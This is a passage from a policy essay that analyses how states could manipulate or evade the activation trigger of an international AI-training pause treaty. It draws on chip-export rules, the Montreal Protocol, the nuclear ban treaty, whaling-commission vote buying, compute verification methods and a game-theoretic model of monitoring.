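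The draft addresses work that moves without hardware by forbidding parties to assist "Banned Research", including by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team reads this as covering a party's people and companies anywhere in the world, so researchers who moved to a non-signatory to continue their work would risk arrest. But Banned Research is mainly about better methods and hardware, so the ban might not cover a company that rented a cluster in D and trained a very large model with existing methods. The training run would still break the draft's limit on such runs if A's government was required to stop it, but A could use the draft's vague wording on "jurisdiction" to exempt a subsidiary in D.

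These rules would make relocation difficult, but they all start only at entry into force. Suppose A accepts the agreement in January, and it enters into force and activates the pause on 1 October. For nine months A's companies may ship as many chips to D as they like, much as the Soviet Union moved weapons east before signing the CFE treaty. From October the companies need approval, but A's register isn't due until late January. If a company secretly ships chips in November, inspectors have no earlier register to compare with A's remaining stock.

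General treaty law covers only part of this period. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed. A mass export of chips just before a pause might violate that duty. But A could answer that its companies were making ordinary investments. If the trigger had gone unmet for years, A could also argue that the delay had released it from the duty.

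Drafters could close the gap by bringing the transfer and register rules into force before the pause itself. The first signatories would then have to restrict their chip exports while their competitors sold freely, possibly for years, which might deter them from joining. A less restrictive option is to keep counting chips exported after a fixed date towards the state they left. In Case 2, shipping 5 units to D would then leave the official share at 78%. This protects the trigger, but those 5 units would still be in D, where inspectors could not enter and the pause would not apply.

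The export rules would also not affect compute that was already abroad. The MIRI team expects this problem to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Researchers outside the agreement could keep that trend going, so an ageing cluster in D might become more dangerous before it became useless.

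### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also risked shifting production to countries outside the treaty. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and to ban exports to non-parties from 1993. Parties later restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it complied with the treaty.

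By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit, because each new member made it more costly for the remaining countries to stay outside. The history fits his argument but can't prove it, because in 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the money may have mattered as much as the trade limits. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes, which made the treaty cheaper to obey. No known substitute would let a state give up training large models without losing much.

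The MIRI team proposes a similar mix for AI. The coalition would reward members with computing access, deny chips to outsiders, and help poorer countries with the costs of monitoring. It could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, but experience with the Montreal Protocol suggests that such a ban would be hard to enforce. The protocol's parties considered banning goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided that this wasn't feasible. Telling from a chatbot's answers where its developer had trained it, or on how many chips, would be much harder than finding the chemicals in a refrigerator.

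### If the chip makers stay outside

Export limits bind only the states that accept them, so they work only if the countries that produce AI chips have joined. The MIRI team agrees and names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants alongside the United States and China. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

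But a compute-share trigger doesn't require any of this. A state can be essential to making chips while owning very few, and in the five-state example that state could be one of the sixty small ones whose share rounds to zero. The pause could then activate in Case 2 while the main chip producer was still outside the agreement and free to sell to C and D. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip went to non-signatories, the signatories' share would fall from 78% to below 75% in about 12 days, and to 50% in about four and a half months. C and D could not build data centres that fast, so the real decline would be slower, but the export rules would not prevent it.

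The United States might also meet the trigger without China, since it may already hold close to 75% of the world's AI compute and would need only a few partners. China would then have its own chip industry outside the agreement. The MIRI team describes China's progress in copying the supply chain as slow, but the team's claim that countries outside the agreement could not make advanced chips depends on China being a member.

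The team replies that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, so those two could press the others to join. This is plausible if both powers want the pause, but less so if one of them is trying to block it, since that government could encourage a chip producer to stay outside. Drafters could instead make membership of the main chip-producing states part of the trigger, much as the Hong Kong Convention required recycling capacity as well as ships. The Netherlands could then veto the pause because of a single company, even if it had almost no AI compute.

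## Can token signatures set off a pause that binds almost no compute?

Token signatures can set off such a pause if the trigger depends only on how many states sign, regardless of how many chips they hold. Suppose the agreement in the five-state example activates at 50 signatures. Fifty of the sixty small states could then start the pause by joining, without any government misreporting or moving chips, while A, B, C, D and E go on training with practically all of the world's 100 units.

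The outcome is worse for A and B if they have already signed. The trigger then requires 48 more signatures, and C can collect those from the small states without signing itself. The pause would stop A and B, with their 70 units, while C, D and E kept 30 units running. Under the 75% trigger, C had to hide 6.7 units to get the same result. A government that foresaw this would wait to sign until its rivals had joined, so a head-count trigger discourages the states with the most compute from signing early. A compound trigger that also required a share of compute would remove the problem.

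A lapse condition makes the pause as easy to end as to trigger. If exactly 50 states have joined, one departure ends it, so anyone with enough influence over one small government can end the pause once that government's notice period expires.

Under a compute-share trigger, all sixty small states could join in Case 1 and the share would stay at 70%. They would affect the share only if chips moved to them. If the agreement counts clusters by location, C could ship 5 units to a small signatory, which would raise the share to 75% and activate the pause. C could no longer use those 5 units for large training runs, but it would keep 7 at home.

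Parties other than C might also want these signatures. A campaign for a pause needs visible progress, and small states are easier to persuade because they have nothing to switch off. Recruiting them has the same effect on the count as gaming, though it isn't strictly gaming because each government decides honestly to join. A large state under public pressure could act more cynically by helping fifty small states bring a weak agreement into force, then arguing that a pause already exists and nobody needs to negotiate a stricter one. It would have to explain why it hadn't joined, but it could say it was waiting for its rivals.

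### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had a head-count trigger. It would take effect 90 days after the 50th state ratified or acceded, as Kimball (2020) explains in *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*. According to SIPRI's *The 50th ratification of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. Honduras became the 50th state to join on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed it, according to JURIST's *UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons passes threshold to enter into force* (2020), so when it took effect it obliged nobody to give up a nuclear weapon.

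By its first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had grown to 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Yet more than 12,000 warheads remained, and the president of the UN General Assembly told delegates that the global stockpile would probably grow, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

Supporters reply that the treaty's purpose was to set a norm. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which led the effort, argued in *Historic Milestone* (2020) that international law had until then banned every weapon of mass destruction except nuclear weapons. One of its member groups expects the treaty to push nuclear-armed states, and the banks and investors within them, towards disarmament. Beyond Nuclear's *Nuke Weapons Ban Win* (2020) compares the treaty with those on landmines and cluster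 munitions, which the United States has never signed. A Guardian article, summarised in Old Dominion University's *Treaty to ban nuclear weapons made official with 50th UN signatory* (2020), called the text "essentially symbolic" but also reported activists' hopes of a gradual deterrent effect.

A head-count trigger was a sensible choice for a treaty meant to set a norm. If entry into force had required all nine nuclear-armed states to join, any one of them could have kept the ban from becoming law. Five years of large stockpiles don't prove that the norm has failed, because norms can take decades to change what governments do.

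A pause has less time to work, because a gradual effect on opinion won't stop either side's next training run if a rival is six months behind. Campaigners might still want a treaty that declares superintelligence unacceptable and takes effect after 50 ratifications. But they would do better to call it a ban in principle, because the public might assume that a "pause" in force means someone has stopped training.

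### Recruiting for the whaling commission

Governments have competed for small members in the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote and no veto. Dippel (2015) argues in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* that these rules make votes worth buying.

Opponents of whaling were the first to benefit from new members joining the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1972, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, but similar proposals fell short of the required three-quarters majority in the IWC that year and in the next two. Between 1978 and 1982, the commission grew from 17 members to almost 40. According to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*, many of the newcomers had never hunted whales but worried about the animals' future,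 and their arrival made a series of conservation measures possible.

In July 1982 the members voted 25 to seven for the moratorium, according to *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. One of EIA's founders had attended the annual meetings to help persuade governments. EIA says ten members were still whaling commercially at the time, so at least three of them did not vote against the ban.

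With seven states opposed, the moratorium needed at least 21 votes in favour for a three-quarters majority, more than the commission's entire membership in 1978. This doesn't prove that the newcomers decided the outcome, since a smaller commission might also have had fewer opponents. Dippel also credits changing attitudes among the older members. He gives the required majority as two-thirds, whereas Greenpeace and Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* both say three-quarters. The moratorium received 78% of the votes cast for or against, which was enough under either rule.

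Japan's side grew later, as the commission expanded from 40 members in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Most wealthy newcomers opposed whaling, while many countries that receive foreign aid, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, sided with Japan. By 2005 the pro-whaling bloc included 25 aid recipients, about 65% of those in the commission. Critics accused Japan of paying for this support with aid, and New Zealand's prime minister said in 2001 that it had been "caught red-handed". Japan has denied buying votes. Britain reportedly persuaded many countries to join the anti-whaling side, though not in exchange for aid.

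### Did aid follow the votes?

Dippel tested the accusation with voting records from the 16 annual meetings between 1991 and 2006. He placed a country in the pro-whaling bloc in any year it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. He looked at how much aid per person the country received from Japan and from three donors that opposed whaling: the United States, Britain and France. The donors' own positions hardly varied. Britain voted with Japan on four of 163 proposals, and the United States on two.

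Dippel tested whether a country that joined Japan's bloc then received more aid from Japan and less from the other three donors than before. If the country had simply become more popular with donors, all four would probably have given more. The full sample covers 148 aid recipients from 1982 to 2006, and the analysis adjusts for population, income, trade and voting in the UN General Assembly.

On average, Japan gave a country about $11 more per person in years when that country voted with the pro-whaling bloc, and the other donors gave $8 to $12 less. Japan's average aid across the sample was only about $7 per person. The next table shows how aid, in dollars per person, changed around the year a country joined the bloc, compared with the period more than five years before it joined.

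| | Japan | United States, Britain and France, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | −0.1 | −8.6 |
| One year before | 0.0 | −12.2 |
| Year of joining | +6.1 | −12.0 |
| One year after | +9.3 | −14.5 |
| Two years after | +18.2 | −17.6 |
| Three or more years after | +18.5 | −19.5 |

Japan's aid barely changed before countries joined and rose afterwards, as expected if Japan were rewarding them. The other donors had already been cutting aid for years. When Dippel adjusts for that earlier trend, the further drop after joining is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Countries may therefore have turned to Japan because they were losing Western aid, rather than losing that aid as punishment. A comparison limited to countries already in the commission does show some sign of punishment.

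Dippel calls the pattern "strongly suggestive" of vote buying by Japan. A few Caribbean islands, such as Dominica and Grenada, account for much of the result for Japan. The result is also less robust when he measures aid in proportional terms, since the increase among existing members is then statistically significant only if he includes years when countries missed the meeting. Aid figures can't show what officials promised each other, so Japan's denial could still be true.

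If Japan did buy votes, they were cheap. At $18 per person, the vote of an island of 100,000 people would cost $1.8 million a year, which would buy fewer than 60 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Fifty such votes would cost $90 million a year, the price of about 2,900 H100s. There aren't fifty states that small, so a real campaign would cost more, but hiding or moving several percent of the world's compute would involve hundreds of thousands of chips.

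The IWC case shows countries joining a body in which they have no direct stake, and a donor apparently rewarding them for it. But it concerns votes inside an existing body. No country's membership activated a treaty, so the case can't show that a government would recruit small states to set off a pause.

The case also suggests that recruits are more useful for blocking decisions than for passing them. Under a three-quarters rule, each vote against a proposal cancels three in favour. Japan's bloc never came close to the three-quarters majority it needed to end the moratorium. In 2006 it did win a simple majority for the St Kitts Declaration, which criticised the debate over whaling as unscientific but changed no catch limit.

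### Votes after activation

Token signatories could have the same kind of influence over a pause once it is running. In the web draft from If Anyone Builds It, every party has one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which sets overall policy and adopts the budget. If A, B and all sixty small states joined, A and B would hold nearly all the compute under the pause but only 2 of the 62 votes.

The conference also elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Ten members are enough for a quorum, so the elected members could meet without the other five. The draft gives no council member a veto, and the ten would have the two-thirds majority needed to appoint or dismiss the Director-General and to authorise exceptions to the training limits.

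A challenge inspection, which the agency makes at short notice on suspicion of cheating, needs a majority of the council. A sponsor with eight friendly council members could therefore block such inspections of its own sites. This would help a state that wanted to keep training while appearing bound by the pause.

Gaining control of the council would take some time, because the conference elects only half of the ten seats each year. The draft also calls for a fair geographic spread, with the details left to an unwritten annex, and the Director-General would have to judge any exception safe. But if the large states came to regret the voting rules, they would struggle to change them. An amendment needs the support of a third of the parties before the others consider it, and it then fails if any party rejects it, so one token signatory could keep the rules as they are.

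The agreement proposed in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues avoids this by giving small states no vote. It has no conference of the parties, only a technical body and the two-power council. The council may invite other parties to its debates and can admit new members. Its members pay the whole budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes.

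Under these rules, a sponsor would gain nothing by recruiting fifty small states unless one of them got a council seat. But the United States or China could apparently obstruct the pause by refusing an inspection of its own data centres, because the council has to approve challenge inspections by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also check on each other through their own intelligence work. That would make a refusal less useful for hiding a violation, though it would still keep inspectors out.

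Dippel suggests double-majority rules, like those in the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, as a middle course for international bodies in general. These rules take account of both states and populations. A pause could use compute instead of population. Suppose A, B, E and the sixty small states have joined, and a decision needs the support of a majority of the states, which must together hold at least 40% of the signatories' compute. The small states then couldn't pass anything by themselves. B and E hold 33 of the 78 units, or 42%, so they could outvote A if enough small states joined them. If the rule required 50% of the compute, A would have a veto, because it holds 58%. Under either threshold, members would have a reason to overstate how many chips they have, so votes would have to depend on inspected figures.

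### What a small state's signature is worth

The strongest argument for including small signatories is that each one closes a possible destination for relocated clusters. If A's companies in Case 2 send chips to a small signatory instead of to D, the share stays at 78%, inspectors can follow the chips, and the pause still applies to them. A compute-share trigger based on location therefore already reflects some of the value of small signatories, because they can keep the share from falling even though they add almost nothing to it.

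Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. A small state that signs a pause gives up the chance to host clusters outside it, which could be valuable if the state has spare electricity and issues permits quickly. Similarly, even a state that has never wanted nuclear weapons gives something up by joining the nuclear ban, because parties may not let another country station such weapons on their territory.

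However, a company that wants to evade the pause needs only one host. If fifty of the sixty small states have signed in Case 2, the company could still go to the other ten, or to C and D, which already have large data centres. The fiftieth signature may add very little if that state could never have powered a large cluster. One signature from a likely host could matter more than a dozen others, much as a few small flag states matter greatly in shipping.

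Small signatories also make a pause more legitimate. If only a few powers had agreed to the chip embargo and military measures in the MIRI drafts, other governments could reasonably suspect them of protecting their own lead. Broad membership would weaken that suspicion and help inspectors, who need customs officers and police in many countries to find smuggled chips.

Drafters can reward these contributions without counting the signatures towards activation. A small state's duties could begin on the day it joins. It would report its chip imports, admit inspectors and refuse any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the limit in the MIRI drafts) that the agency had not registered. Companies would then have fewer places to move their chips before activation, when they have the most reason to move them. The duties would be light for a state with no large clusters, so refusing them would suggest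 that it was only lending its name.

In return, the state could receive computing access and help with monitoring costs from the start, as well as a vote under the double-majority rule. The agency could publish the number of states closed to unregistered clusters separately from the share of compute that decides activation. Campaigners could then announce the fiftieth state to join as a milestone without anyone mistaking it for the start of the pause.

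The harder problem is making membership in the coalition worth more to a small state than hosting a cluster. Three units of chips cost around $16 billion at the 2025 price, so a company looking for a foreign site could offer a small government far more investment than the $18 per person that Japan appears to have paid. The coalition would have to compete with such offers only in the few small states that could power a cluster of that size.

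## Would other states notice the manipulation in time?

Before the pause is activated, other states need to estimate compute precisely enough to tell whether the signatories are above or below the threshold. After activation, they need to detect a violation before it produces a dangerous advance.

Trigger fraud involves more than a hundred times as much hardware as a secret, forbidden training run. C has to hide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to activate the pause in Case 1. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s running at their full rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in their draft, in 1.2 days. At half that speed, they would need less than three days.

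Several kinds of evidence could contradict a false declaration or reveal a cluster that has moved:

| Evidence | What it measures | Known error or delay | Works in a non-signatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips made, and who bought them | Perhaps 5% of chips have no known owner | Yes, if its suppliers share their records |
| Power use | Electricity drawn by a site | The same power can run very different amounts of compute | Meter records only with local help |
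| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts | Yes |
| Inspections | The chips in a particular building | Accurate there, but silent about other buildings | Only by invitation |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know | No known error rate, and unpredictable timing | Yes, at some risk to the informant |

### Following the chips on paper

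Sales records are a good starting point because so few companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip and server makers. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Foreign inspectors could check samples instead of reading every company's books.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, report in *How to Catch a GPU* that public research by Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch gives the same total in that unit. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

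A million chips is about 5% of the total, so that gap is slightly too small for C to hide 6.7 units in Case 1. But it is large enough for the roughly 4 units that C must invent to block the pause in Case 2. C could claim to own most of the missing chips, and other states couldn't use the sales records to disprove it.

Existing records are better suited to counting compute by owner than by location. Epoch's catalogue of data centres includes only the largest sites and covers 15% of the world's AI chips. Customs data can show which country a shipment went to, but the chips may move again.

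Records also miss smuggled chips and reveal little about a country that makes its own chips and keeps its production figures secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry that tracks each chip from one holder to the next. This would help most with chips made after the registry opened, since somebody would still have to work out who had held the older ones.

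### Power and satellite images

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Such a site needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Electricity meters would also show steady demand day and night, unlike that of most businesses. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts.

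Power is also a poor measure of compute unless analysts know which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. An analyst who knew the site's power draw but confused old chips with new ones could misjudge its compute by that factor.

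Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but they can miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence is one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult to hide one at the upper end of that range.

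The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or watching finished ones. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Such images could expose a state that counted an unfinished data centre in its total, but they could not show whether the racks in a finished one were empty.

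The other site in that study, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, has a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Epoch's estimates from its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. If C's compute were equally uncertain, estimates of its 12 units could range from 8 to 20. Errors at many sites might partly cancel out, but not if the method overestimated every site or underestimated every site.

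Some data centres are now so large that miscounting just one could also put the signatories on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that xAI's Colossus 2 will have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is about 8 units in the five-state example. Large data centres open in stages, and companies don't always say when each stage will start, so an estimate could include a site's final capacity too early.

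### Inspectors and informants

An inspector inside a large data centre can see at once what it is. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to any site with unusually high power use, even if its operator claims it is an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also proposes checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, and using images and suppliers' documents to choose other sites to visit. States that have not signed the agreement can refuse all of these measures.

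A secret data centre needs builders, cooling technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal what monitoring equipment can't detect. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but consider interviews less dependable. An agreement can't legally protect whistleblowers in a non-signatory's territory, although it could offer them asylum.

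These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise uses an informal assessment of costs and benefits to rank 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including some aimed at covert projects. Nobody has publicly run a trial in which one team hides clusters and another looks for them.

### Is the estimate good enough for the trigger?

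To hide 1.1 million H100-equivalents, C would need about 115 secret sites of 10,000 each, or eleven of 100,000. Other states would probably notice some of these sites, and they wouldn't have to find them all. Even if C hid all 12 of its units in Case 1, the pause would not activate if other states found less than half of them (just over 5.3).

Close to the threshold, however, catching C in a lie would not be enough to determine whether the signatories had reached it. If C's compute could be anywhere between 8 and 20 units in Case 2, the signatories' share could be anywhere between 72% and 81%. More evidence would narrow that range, but collecting it takes time, as the 12-week ballast water recount showed. The available methods are good enough when the signatories are well above or below the threshold, but not when they are within a few percentage points of it.

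Most of this evidence, like the register in the web draft, would arrive too late for the trigger. Appendix D of the paper by Scher and colleagues explains how to locate existing chips, but its timetable starts when the agreement takes effect. Governments should, however, already be tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then.

### Finding a cluster after activation

Once the agreement is in force, Appendix D sets deadlines for registering clusters, starting with the largest:

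| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities, so registration would cover most of them quickly even if small clusters took years.

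A hidden cluster has no such deadline. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the limit in 12 days and would be well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as dangerous work needs fewer chips, the search for hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

A state could break the limit without making a dangerous advance, though. Scher and colleagues set their limit cautiously, and developers have already trained models above it. Other states have more time to detect a violation if the cheater is further from a dangerous advance.

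### How long do the others have?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this time for a pause between two countries. Gan assumes that one country is six months behind the other when both stop improving their AI, and that both continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower had been learning from the leader's progress, and would have less left to learn as it got closer.

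The countries then play a game in four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If the monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the other country can restart its own programme, which returns both to the race.

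Before monitoring costs, each country values cooperation at 2.5 and a race at 1. A secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2 to the cheater and 0.6 to the country that keeps waiting. A country that discovers cheating therefore prefers to restart rather than keep waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

Let p be the probability that the others detect cheating in time. The cheater can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2. Cooperation is at least as good when

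p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%

Other states detect manipulation at random, at a rate of m findings a month. If they have w months to respond, the probability that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m × w must be about 0.383, so with 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.032. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between the payoffs from cooperating and racing. So m can't exceed 0.0556, and w must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

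The time a follower needs to overtake the leader by cheating shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months while neither country's AI advances, so a follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but more compute to close it with. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. From month 18.9 it would need less than 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would then cost more than cooperation is worth. A fixed inspection standard can fail even sooner. If inspectors take ten months to discover cheating that began at month 12, the follower has already overtaken the leader.

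Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also fixes the time the follower has to answer a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, and lets each country respond immediately. The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
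|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The delay before restarting is especially important for a treaty. If the leader had to give four months' notice before restarting, as Finke recommends for withdrawal, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 10.9 months. Interpolating between Gan's figures gives a catch-up time that long for only about the first four months of the pause. With the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, cooperation would not be supportable even on the first day. The agreement could avoid this by letting a country restart as soon as inspectors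 confirmed that another had cheated.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, but in his simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after its planned restart. His payoffs are also based on a milder danger than the simulation, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. With the simulation's risks, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

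Even when deterrence works, other states would probably not notice cheating in time. A secret advance would have a 32% chance of being detected and a 68% chance of succeeding. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 5.2, and neither would pay more than 1.5.

The model leaves out manipulation of the trigger. It has only two countries, and the agreement starts when both accept, so there is no share of compute to distort and no third country to benefit. Every finding is public and true, so no government can stall the pause with a false accusation. Gan lists false findings and private monitoring among the complications that could make cooperation harder, and says repeated negotiations might make it easier.

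Trigger fraud could still shorten the time that Gan calculates, because A could use chips it hid from the count to speed up a secret advance. The other states would then have less time to respond than they thought.

### When penalties don't deter

Gan's 32% is one case of a more general rule. Cheating is unattractive when

probability of detection × penalty > gain

The penalty here is everything the cheater loses if the others catch it, including any of the gain it has to give up. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 40, the probability of detection must be higher than 25% to deter cheating. If the penalty is only 20, it must be higher than 50%. If the penalty is 8, even certain detection won't deter the cheater.

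A state that never joined would probably face only small penalties. When C hides chips in Case 1, it breaks no duty under the agreement, and it has no membership to lose. A false declaration alone would not justify the MIRI draft's protective actions, which apply only to the pursuit of superintelligence. Other governments could still impose sanctions if they agreed that C had lied and were willing to lose trade with it. Few would attack a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

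A signatory can escape some penalties by leaving. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite United Nations sanctions. A state leaving a pause might likewise refuse to give up its large clusters, even if the agreement required it to.

They also suggest penalties that a state couldn't avoid by withdrawing. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, or build chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. These measures need preparation and the owner's consent, so they wouldn't affect chips that C held outside the agreement.

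Correcting the count quickly may work better against C than a penalty. Suppose C gains 1 for every month that A and B pause. If A and B discover the false declaration after two months, C gains 2 if they may restart at once, but 14 if they must first give 12 months' notice.

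## Which trigger designs resist which tactic?

Penalties do little to deter a non-signatory, so most of the protection against C has to come from the trigger itself. The table compares six designs in the same two cases as before. In Case 1, A and B hold 70 of the world's 100 units. In Case 2, E also signs, which brings the total to 78. The compute-share triggers have a 75% threshold and count clusters by location. The compound trigger requires A and B by name as well as 75% of independently estimated compute. The design in the last row is a list of the large AI powers and the states that make the chips.

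| Design | Misstating one's own compute | Overstating a rival's compute | Moving clusters to non-signatories | Token signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | Resists. Nobody counts chips. | Resists. A rival's chips don't change the number of members. | Resists, though the chips that leave escape the pause. | Fails. Fifty states with no chips can meet it. |
| Compute share from self-reports | Fails. C activates the pause in Case 1 by hiding 6.7 units. | Mostly resists. A can dispute C's figure but can't replace it. | Fails. Moving just over 3 units blocks the pause in Case 2. | Resists. States with no chips add nothing to the share. |
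| Compute share from independent estimates | Partly resists. C must fool estimators who may hold its suppliers' sales records. | Partly fails. Just over 4 extra units for C block Case 2, and A can feed the estimators selected evidence. | Fails. An accurate estimate records the move and lowers the share. | Resists. All sixty small states together leave Case 1 at 70%. |
| Named list | Resists if the treaty gives names. Under a size limit, D could misstate its way on or off the list. | Resists. The list involves no estimates. | Resists, but a listed state can join after its companies have moved clusters abroad. | Resists. States off the list can't help to meet it. |
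| Compound trigger | Resists a false start better than a share alone, because C can't fake B's signature. | Partly fails. A can still block by inflating C's share. | Fails. The share condition breaks as easily as before. | Resists. The small states supply neither the names nor the compute. |
| List including chip producers | Resists. No figures enter the trigger. | Resists, for want of any estimate to inflate. | Resists, and the producers' export rules slow the growth of clusters outside. | Resists. A producer with few chips counts because of its factories. |

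The lists resist cheating best because accession is public, so nobody can forge or miscount it. But a listed state that wants to prevent a pause doesn't need to cheat, because it can refuse to join.

The compound trigger protects better against false starts than against blocking. C would have to fake every condition to start a pause falsely, while A could prevent one by keeping only the weakest condition from being met. Each added condition makes a false start harder but gives states that want to block a pause another target.

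### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that a long list of names can have drawbacks. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these states had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty. The drafters wrote the names into an annex, so no state could get off the list by closing a reactor, the way D could get under a size limit by shedding a little compute.

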